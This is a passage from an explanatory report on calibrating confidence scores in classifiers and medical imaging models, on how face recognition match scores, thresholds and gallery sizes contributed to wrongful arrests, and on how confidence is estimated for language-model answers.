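Platt scaling assumes that the error follows an S-shaped curve. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested it on ten types of model and found that the curve suited some of them, including support vector machines, but not naive Bayes, a simple method that pushes scores towards 0% and 100%. Platt scaling slightly harmed models that were already well calibrated, including the neural networks of 2005, by pulling scores away from the extremes. A developer should therefore check that a model needs correcting before applying it. According to the scikit-learn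 manual, Platt scaling can also do badly when one class is much rarer than the other, which is common in medical screening.

### Isotonic regression

The only assumption isotonic regression makes about the shape of the error is that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration cases by score and fits a series of steps that never go down, keeping the squared error as small as possible.

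Suppose a calibration set has only five scans. In order of score, from lowest to highest, they are healthy, diseased, healthy, diseased and diseased, or 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third results are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average. The corrected probabilities of disease are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The program would then give the next high-scoring scan a 100% probability of disease on the evidence of two patients.

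With more data, this freedom becomes an advantage. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 cases to 8,192 on eight tasks. Platt scaling gave the lower squared error with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Another drawback of isotonic regression is that its steps can give the same corrected score to cases with different original scores. A clinic that reviews the least certain scans first would lose the order within each step.

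A system with many classes needs far more data because the usual approach fits a separate isotonic curve for each class. Guo and colleagues compared several corrections on such systems. Their most flexible method, matrix scaling, recalculates each class's raw score from all the others. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of their networks.

| Network and pictures | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
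|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| 50 layers, 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.8% | Could not be fitted |

For CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 numbers to 5,000 pictures and made calibration worse than no correction at all. Temperature scaling did best in all four rows. The researchers used only 15 bins, so the true calibration errors after correction may be higher. The ranking is still a good reason to try temperature scaling first on a system with many classes.

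### Combining several networks or several passes

These corrections rescale a score that the classifier has already produced, so they add no information about the picture. An ensemble does add information, because the developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their shares. If three networks give "dog" 90%, 85% and 30%, the ensemble's score is 68%. A product that used only the first network would display 90%, and nobody would know that another network gave 30%.

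An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and about five times as much storage. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. To check whether the benefit came merely from having a larger system, they also tested single networks with twice as many filters, which did no better than the original networks on moderately or heavily distorted pictures.

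Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same picture through the network many times and average the results. One large comparison used 50 passes per picture, which takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a single pass.

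Averaging can also make a system underconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw this in random forests, which average many decision trees. When the right probability is 0%, trees can only err upwards, so the average is too high unless every tree gives 0%. Ensembles may therefore need correcting too. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks for their eight tasks and found them better calibrated than single networks. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave the best results on data from other places or scanners. On several tasks, applying it after averaging worked better for familiar data.

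### Prediction sets

A product can express uncertainty by listing several possible answers, such as "dog or fox". Conformal prediction is a way to build these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a basic version that works with any classifier. A developer who has 500 calibration cases and wants 90% of the sets to contain the right answer would take these steps.

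1. Run the classifier on each case and subtract the share it gave to the correct class from 1. If the picture shows a fox and "fox" received 30%, the result is 0.70. A large number means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 500 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 501 by 0.9, which gives 450.9, and round up to 451. The 451st smallest number is the cut-off.
4. For each new picture, list every class whose share is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

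If the cut-off is 0.80, the list includes every class with a share of 20% or more. A picture scored 84% dog, 11% cat and 4% fox gets the list "dog". One scored 55% dog, 35% fox and 10% cat gets "dog or fox". A harder picture usually gets a longer list, so the user can see that the classifier could not narrow down the answer.

The method works because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 500 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions among them. The set includes the right answer when that number falls in one of the first 451 positions, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. The classifier's shares don't have to be accurate for this to hold. If they were random, the sets would still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they would be too long to be useful.

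The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. It also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 500 cases, the true figure will usually lie between 87% and 93%.

The guarantee's main limitation is that it covers patients as a whole, not each patient. If 80% of patients are easy cases whose sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and the other 20% are hard cases whose sets contain it only 70% of the time, the overall figure is 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to fall short of its target for hard groups and exceed it for easy ones. They recommend a variant that adds classes in order of their shares until the total passes a cut-off. A developer can also calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but needs enough labelled cases in every group.

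For the same reason, sets with one label may contain the correct label more or less often than 90% of the time. Single-label sets might be right in 97% of cases and longer ones in 80%, or the other way round, so a buyer should ask for both figures. A later section covers how people use prediction sets.

When the output is a number, such as a patient's age or the width of a tumour, conformal prediction gives a range. The developer trains a model to estimate a low and a high value, measures how far the true values fall outside that range in the calibration cases, and widens or narrows the range accordingly.

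### Declining to answer

Many products use confidence scores mainly to decide which cases a person should handle. The system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors but also fewer answers. The following figures show this trade-off for the 1,000 answers in the earlier example.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
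|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% |
| 80% | 800 | 165 | 20.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 75 | 15.0% |

Under the strictest rule, people would have to handle 500 cases, including 320 that the classifier had got right. A hospital would have to decide whether avoiding 180 errors was worth the work.

Only the order of the scores affects this table. If temperature scaling lowered the scores to 56%, 69% and 85%, the three groups would stay the same. Calibration matters when someone chooses the threshold by taking the scores literally. A hospital that wanted an error rate of at most 5% might accept only answers marked 95%, but 15% of those answers would be wrong.

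Researchers have proposed many scores that are supposed to detect errors better than the plain softmax score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that four research fields were working on this problem, each with its own tests, and seldom compared their methods with one another's. Some of the tests also measured the wrong thing. Researchers in one field tested whether a method could pick out unfamiliar pictures, even though a classifier may label an unfamiliar picture correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Another common test measured how well a method separated right answers from wrong ones but ignored how many were wrong, so a method that made the classifier worse could still do well if the extra errors were easy to spot.

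Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods on a single measure, the error rate among answered cases averaged over all possible thresholds. They used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, and tested many kinds of change in the data. None of the proposed methods beat the plain softmax score across all these tests. On the wildlife photographs, the average error rate was 6.2% with the softmax score and 14.3% with ConfidNet, which adds a network trained to estimate the probability of the correct class. Methods designed for unfamiliar images did best only when the images were very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

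Monte Carlo dropout often helped a conventional network, but it raised a Vision Transformer's average error rate from 6% to 30% on tissue slides unlike those used in training. A developer who adds it should therefore test it on data that differs from the training data in the ways likely to occur in use.

The comparison also found that when one raw score is much larger than the rest, standard 32-bit precision rounds the top softmax share to exactly 1. This happened to 82% of a Vision Transformer's scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so most of the pictures tied for the highest confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or applying temperature scaling before softmax.

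The classifier in the example made 255 errors. If it had given those answers its lowest scores, it could have abstained on them and answered the other 745 cases without a mistake. Rabanser's (2025) thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the gap between real and ideal abstention to five sources, including inherently ambiguous cases, models too weak for the task and scores that put cases in the wrong order. Rabanser concludes that calibration alone cannot correct the order, and proposes a method that needs less computation than an ensemble. It compares the predictions of copies of a single network saved at different points during training. Frequent changes of answer suggest a difficult case. Rabanser reports that this method matches or beats the best existing methods for abstention, although each new case still has to pass through several copies.

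### How dataset shift breaks a corrected score

Every correction described so far depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. Dataset shift is a difference between the two, which can come from a new scanner, younger patients or a change in how common a disease is.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested confidence scores on two standard collections of photographs, which they distorted in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures gave well-calibrated scores for clean and slightly distorted ones. Its calibration error rose steeply as the distortion increased, though it still did better than no correction. Ensembles performed best under distortion. The researchers also gave a classifier of handwritten digits pictures that contained no digits, and most of the methods assigned high confidence to its answers.

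Those distortions were artificial. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a change that hospitals do face, the move to scans from a different hospital. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, using about 191,000 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They then tested the networks on about 1,800 X-rays from another hospital's collection, MIMIC-CXR. They measured each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a scan with the condition higher than one without it. For collapsed lungs, DenseNet's AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.810. The other three results each fell by about 0.08.

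The researchers had fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 Stanford scans. They then applied it unchanged at the second hospital.

| Network and condition | ECE before correction | ECE after | Average confidence in wrong answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72% | 76% |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79% | 82% |
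| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70% | 74% |

The correction brought essentially no improvement in calibration at the second hospital, and it made the wrong answers look more certain. Zhang and colleagues stress the rise in confidence, but it follows from the temperatures used. The networks had been underconfident on the Stanford scans, so all four temperatures were below one (0.75 to 0.82), which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The lack of improvement in calibration is stronger evidence against the correction. The calibration set was also small, at 202 scans, and a larger one might have given somewhat different temperatures.

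Heatmaps of the areas that influenced DenseNet's most confident answers suggest why it did badly on collapsed lungs. The network had relied on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct answers, and in all eight cases where it confidently reported a collapsed lung that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects the Stanford patients, many of whose lungs may have collapsed after doctors inserted a catheter on the right side. A correction fitted at Stanford could not reveal this shortcut, because it worked on the patients there.

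Lehmann and colleagues found the same weakness in models for satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the average calibration error under fairly heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Replacing the network's final layer with a different statistical model roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but none of their three remedies restored good calibration.

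Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the calibration set, about one for every ten original cases. This improved calibration on shifted data, even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the added pictures. Temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a newer method designed for dataset shift. But adding the pictures often made calibration worse on familiar data, probably because unrelated pictures lower confidence everywhere. It also tended to harm ensembles, for which temperature scaling without the pictures worked better.

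Prediction sets fail in the same way. If a new scanner produces blurrier images, the correct class will tend to get a smaller share and so will miss the cut-off more often. Sets that the vendor advertised as containing the right answer 90% of the time might then contain it only 75%, and the display would look no different.

### What to monitor and when to refit

Without labelling any cases, a hospital can track average confidence, the share of cases the system leaves unanswered, the size of prediction sets, and the mix of scanners and patients. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate. Steady confidence is weak evidence that the system is still working properly, because a network can assign equally high confidence to unfamiliar images.

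To check whether the scores still match the results, the hospital has to label a random sample of recent cases and repeat the comparison described in the previous section. The sample should include cases that the system answered confidently, because doctors already review the ones it declined, and a check limited to those would miss the most dangerous errors. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a fall in accuracy. If answers marked 90% were now right only 85% of the time, a sample of 500 such answers would show a statistically significant fall about 93% of the time, but a sample of 200 would do so only 63%.

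The hospital or its vendor should refit the correction whenever the labelled sample shows a gap too large to be chance. They should also refit it after a software update, which can change the raw scores even if accuracy stays the same. Before relying on the scores at a new site, with a new scanner or for a new group of patients, they should check the correction. Refitting takes seconds of computation, so nearly all of the work is in labelling cases. With a few hundred local cases, temperature or Platt scaling is safer.

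Refitting cannot restore a model's lost ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. If the second hospital in Zhang and colleagues' study had fitted a new temperature on its own scans, DenseNet's confidence might have come closer to its accuracy. But its AUC for collapsed lungs would have stayed at 0.810, because with two classes a temperature never changes the ranking of the scans. To raise the AUC, the hospital would have to retrain the network on scans like its own or buy a different product.

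## Face recognition scores, thresholds and base rates

Face-matching systems also give each result a score, often shown as a percentage, but the score measures how similar two photographs are. The chance that they show the same person also depends on factors such as how many faces the system searched and how likely the person sought was to be among them. Several people in the United States have gone to jail after police treated a match as an identification.

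### How a face becomes a score

A search starts with a probe image, which is a photograph of an unknown person, and a gallery of photographs of known people, such as mugshots or driving-licence pictures. The software finds the face in the probe image, may resize or enhance it, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, until pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. A single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose.

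The system then compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists a and b number by number, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the lists:

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that templates had only three numbers, and that the probe's were 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A gallery face with 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would have a similarity of 0.96, and one with 0, 0.6 and 0.8 would have a similarity of 0.48. (All three lists have a length of one, so the division changes nothing.)

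The vendor decides how to display these results. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. One vendor might multiply it by 100 and show 96% and 48%, while another might map the whole range onto 0 to 100 and show 98% and 74% for the same faces. Other systems use a scale up to 1,000. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, points out that people sometimes call the result a "confidence score", although a score of 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect.

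### What a threshold does

A face recognition system reports a match when the score for two pictures is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where pictures of two different people score above it, but increases misses, where two pictures of the same person score below it.

The right threshold depends on who will check the results. After the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, the suspect would not give his name, so officials searched the state's database for his face. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* that the threshold can be close to zero in such a case, because investigators have time to look through a ranked list. An organisation that runs a huge number of searches or has few staff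 needs a high threshold.

At most one person on a ranked list of candidates can be the suspect, so the others are all wrong matches. If the suspect is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is a wrong match.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A search compares one face with every face in the gallery, so even a low rate can produce an error in most searches. Buyers therefore need to know whether an error rate refers to comparisons or to searches. The research firm Forrester advised companies to accept a false positive rate of no more than one in 50,000. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return about 20 wrong people if the rate referred to comparisons, but only one search in 50,000 would return a wrong person if it referred to searches.

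### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose the police are looking for someone who has a 50% chance of being in the gallery. If the person is there, the system finds them 90% of the time, and its false match rate is one in a million. With a gallery of one million faces, an average search returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 correct candidates and 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 false one. The share of returned candidates who are the right person is

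0.45 / (0.45 + 1) = 31%

With the same software, photograph and threshold but a gallery of 10,000, the average number of false candidates falls to 0.01, and the share of candidates who are correct matches rises to 0.45 / 0.46, or 98%.

The chance that the person is in the gallery matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation for a 2% chance and adds a gallery of 38.5 million images, the number in a Florida police system described below.

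| Faces in gallery | False candidates per search | Share right, 50% chance of being in gallery | Share right, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% | 64% |
| 1 million | 1 | 31% | 1.8% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 1.2% | 0.05% |

In some police work, fewer than 50% of the suspects searched for may be in the gallery. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%. Misses and poor photographs also lower that success rate, but unless the software missed nearly all the suspects who were in the galleries, the proportion who were there must be far below 50%.

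A higher threshold can offset the extra false matches that a large gallery produces. If the threshold cut the false match rate to one in 100 million and detection to 80%, about 98% of the candidates from the gallery of one million would be correct matches. But the police would miss one in five of the people who were there, instead of one in ten.

The calculation also uses a false match rate averaged over pairs of strangers. Relatives look more alike than strangers do, and a blurred probe image can resemble many people. Some systems also have higher false match rates for some ethnic groups. If the rate for one group were ten times the average, the share of correct candidates from the gallery of 10,000 would fall from 98% to 82% for that group.

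A developer could use Platt scaling, described in the previous section, to turn similarity scores into probabilities. But those probabilities would hold only for searches with the same mix of matching and non-matching pairs as the calibration set. Suppose half the pairs in the set are matches, meaning both images show the same person, and 93% of the pairs with a certain score are matches. If a gallery holds a million faces and there is a 50% chance that the suspect's is among them, a face with the same score would have only about a one in 150,000 chance of being the suspect's. No formula fitted to the score alone can correct for this, because the score contains no information about the size of the gallery or the rest of the investigation.

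### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by searching 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of the US Congress. The ACLU used Amazon's default threshold of 80%. *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018) reports that the system falsely matched 28 of the 535 members. African-American and Latino members made up a disproportionate share of those falsely matched.

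The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the false match rate was about one in 480,000, yet 5% of the searches produced a false match. All 28 matches were wrong, although each had a score of at least 80%.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. On 26 July, a spokeswoman said that the company recommended 95% for police work, and that officers almost always used Rekognition to narrow down the candidates before people reviewed the results. The next day Matt Wood, a senior manager at Amazon, recommended 99% in a blog post and said that police should treat a match as only one input among others. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reproduces part of the post.

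In its reply, the ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon had gone from a default of 80% to 95% and then 99% within 48 hours. It also cited a June 2017 blog post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office that showed how to search arrest photographs with a threshold of 85%. Singer found that Amazon's website used 80% in an example about matching employees to their work badges.

Amazon also repeated the test at 99% with a gallery 30 times larger, and reported no false matches. If it searched for the same 535 people, it made about 400 million comparisons without a false match, which is good evidence that the threshold makes a large difference. But this result doesn't show how many true matches Rekognition missed at 99%, and Route Fifty gives no figure for that. The ACLU did not answer Route Fifty's questions about whether it would repeat its test at a higher threshold and measure missed matches.

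Grother agreed with Amazon about the threshold in the ACLU's test. He did not think anyone would claim it was appropriate, and he said users are always responsible for choosing a threshold. The ACLU's complaint about the default is still fair, because a police department that followed Amazon's own example from 2017 would have used 85%.

Singer called the number a similarity score, the ACLU called it a "match rate" and Amazon called it "confidence". Amazon said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals with reasonable certainty. The figure for a hot dog is a classifier's confidence in a label, whereas the figure for a face is the similarity of two templates. Amazon's wording treated both as measures of certainty, so a customer could easily have concluded that a match at 95% was wrong one time in 20.

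### The Jacksonville arrests

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The officer in charge circulated images from the restaurant's cameras, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACES, a system with more than 38.5 million mugshots and driving-licence photographs. The officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town.

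Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU of Florida's complaint, which the court has yet to test, alleges that the probe images were phone photographs of a computer screen, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow. It also alleges that the sergeant did not mention how many candidates the search had returned or what the others had scored. The complaint gives no false match rate for FACES at 93%. If the rate were one in a million, each search would return about 38 false matches.

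The police then put Dillon's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen most of the incident. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" it was him. Her identification was not independent of the face match. The system had selected Dillon because he resembled the man on camera, and the police had chosen the other five because they resembled Dillon, so a witness who remembered the culprit would naturally pick Dillon even if he was innocent. According to the complaint, in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face match, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

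Plenty of evidence suggested that Dillon was the wrong man. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county. The warrant application included the 93% match but neither of these facts. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the charges were dropped.

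Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* correctly calls the 93% a similarity score. The officer used the word "match", which makes the same figure sound like a finding about identity.

The sheriff's office was also involved in the arrest of Jalil Richardson, whom its software flagged as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that he spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) reports another wrongful arrest by the same office, of a 38-year-old man.

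Fifteen known cases are too few to estimate how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and many errors may never become public. The score was also not the only problem, since a careful officer could have cleared Dillon or Richardson with evidence already available. But an officer who expected dozens of false matches would have had a much stronger reason to check that evidence.

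### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. At this stage of the case, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits.

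The ruling allows the lawsuit to continue but does not decide whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, broke the law. As a trial court's decision, it does not bind other courts. It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, and in Jacksonville Beach the police could have cited a line-up as corroboration.

The judge also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who reads only that software produced a match cannot tell whether the search could be expected to return almost no innocent people, one, or 38.

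### Police searches in Britain

British police run roughly 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test by the National Physical Laboratory reports that when the right person was in the gallery, the system returned them in more than 99% of searches. This detection rate does not measure how often a returned face is the right one, since a system that returned all 19 million faces would score 100%. The test also found that, in limited circumstances, the system was more likely to return innocent people from some demographic groups. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings without significant differences between groups.

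The Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. Trained operators compare the faces, an investigator reviews any match they confirm, and the police treat the result as intelligence, a lead to follow up. At the department's request, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary inspected how well this works and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few checks before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match. Inspectors also found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures of several people, and they warned that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

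The inspectors' findings weaken the argument, which Amazon also made in 2018, that human review makes the software's errors tolerable. Review is hard even for well-trained people, because every false candidate looks like the suspect. According to the Dillon complaint, professional facial examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated tasks. Review probably removes many false matches, but the police should not treat a reviewer's agreement as independent confirmation.

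The meaning of the score was unclear even in coverage of the inspection. Bot Mutiny describes a campaigner who was alarmed that officers treated a match as evidence rather than "a probability score", but a match is not a probability score either.

### An immigration app that ICE calls definitive

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street and check their immigration status. ICE has told lawmakers that the app's result is "definitive" and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a border official's testimony about a raid in Oregon in which the app returned two different names for one woman, both wrong. Agents had warning of an error only because the two names differed.

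The size of the databases makes "definitive" an especially strong claim. Mobile Fortify draws on government collections with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026). If one search covered them all, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 1,200 false matches. Reducing that to one false match per 100 searches would require a rate of one in 120 billion. Many people have several images in the collections, and the app may search only some of them, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem rather than estimate the app's accuracy.

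In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, EPIC (2025) and other civil liberties groups wrote that they knew of no other US law enforcement agency that allowed a face match to be a final determination. Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The department's most recent known policy also forbids using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. The groups cite NIST studies that found higher error rates for women and people of colour, and add that photographs taken in the street are probably worse than those taken in controlled conditions. They would oppose the app even if it were perfectly accurate, because it gives agents access to large amounts of personal data.

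A confidence score would not settle that objection, and it would help little if agents had to accept the result as final. For the score to be useful, agents would need permission to doubt the match and instructions about what to check next.

### What to disclose about a match

Hiding the score would have kept "93%" out of Dillon's warrant, but it would also conceal that some matches are weak. In 2015, an analyst in Jacksonville sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's name and criminal history, identifying him as the likely culprit in a $50 crack cocaine case. According to the Dillon complaint, the system had assigned the match low confidence, and Lynch could not obtain enough information before trial to challenge it. A defendant's expert needs the score, the rest of the candidate list and the probe image, so the police should at least keep them on file.

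Showing investigators the raw score is more likely to mislead them, particularly if it has a percent sign. Scores from different vendors are also not comparable. A British government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead. This is not necessarily more lenient than a threshold of 80% on another system, because the two scales may be unrelated. If investigators see a candidate's score, they should also see the other candidates' scores. An officer would find a score of 93% less convincing after learning that a stranger in another city had scored 92.8%.

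Error rates at the threshold in use are more informative than the score alone. The investigator or buyer needs to know the size of the gallery, and the false match and miss rates measured on photographs like those in the case, given separately for the main demographic groups. Tests such as NIST's let buyers compare algorithms on the same pictures, but a vendor's result on clear portraits is a poor guide to accuracy on a phone photograph of a screen. Accuracy claims in sales material need the same details. A later section discusses such claims, including the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the face recognition company IntelliVision.

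The error rate of a live system, which scans passers-by and raises an alarm when a face resembles one on a watchlist, depends on whether errors are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or 0.0007%. But someone whom the police stop after an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which could be as high as 7% if each arrest followed a separate correct alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

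The Holyhead log avoids some of this confusion by listing the threshold, the size of the watchlist, and the number of faces scanned and alerts raised. In one three-day deployment, the system compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 and raised no alerts. Those roughly four million comparisons produced no false matches, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as one in 1.3 million. The result doesn't show how often the system misses people, because nobody knows whether anyone on the watchlist walked past. London's Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million people scanned in Croydon, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

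Error rates at a threshold treat every match above it alike, however strong or weak. Forensic scientists have a measure for the strength of a single comparison, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the pictures show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people

Suppose a score occurs in 2% of comparisons between pictures of the same person, and in one in ten million comparisons between pictures of different people. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.0000001, or 200,000. To get a probability, an investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds, before the comparison, that the two pictures show the same person, then converts the result. If the suspect has a 50% chance of being in a gallery of one million, the odds that any one face in it is the suspect's start at about 1 to 2,000,000. Multiplying by 200,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, or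 a 9% chance that this is the right person. In a gallery of 10,000, the same score gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

A likelihood ratio keeps the facial evidence separate from everything else an investigator knows. A vendor can estimate the ratio without knowing the case, and the police can then consider the size of the gallery, an alibi or a home 300 miles away. But the ratio is easy to misread, and a juror who hears "200,000" may think the odds of guilt are 200,000 to one. Estimating the ratio also requires a large set of test comparisons with similar images. A ratio calculated from sharp portraits would greatly overstate the evidence from a shadowed face on a photographed screen.

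Error rates at the threshold are therefore better for everyday police work, and likelihood ratios should be reserved for trained examiners who have suitable test data. Investigators should not have to calculate the expected number of false matches themselves. The system could state it beside the results, for example, "A search of this gallery returns one wrong person on average, even if the suspect is not in it." Any warrant application that relies on a match should include the same sentence. Laws that set a minimum accuracy, which a later section covers, would also have to specify a threshold and a gallery size, because software that is right 98% of the time in a gallery of 10,000 may be right only 31% of the time in a gallery of a million.

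## Confidence in the answers of language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answers instead of choosing them from a fixed list. It builds a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does with an image classifier's scores. None of these probabilities is the probability that the answer is true.

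### Why an answer has no single probability

The same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 25%, "The capital is Canberra" 15% and "Sydney" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although the right answer has a probability of 90%. The probabilities of three wordings are easy to add up, but as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can do the same for every wording of a longer answer.

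A single confidence score is ambiguous when an answer makes several claims. A short biography might give a birth date, two degrees, four jobs and a prize. A reader who sees "80%" beside it can't tell whether that is the chance that each claim is right or the chance that the whole biography is. If each of the eight claims independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 17%.

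### Three ways to get a figure

The cheapest figure comes from the token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the exact text:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If "Canberra" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 95% and 80%, the probability of the answer is their product, 68%. The product shrinks with every token, so a sentence of 20 tokens at 95% each gets 36%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. That gives 88% for the three-token answer and 95% for the sentence.

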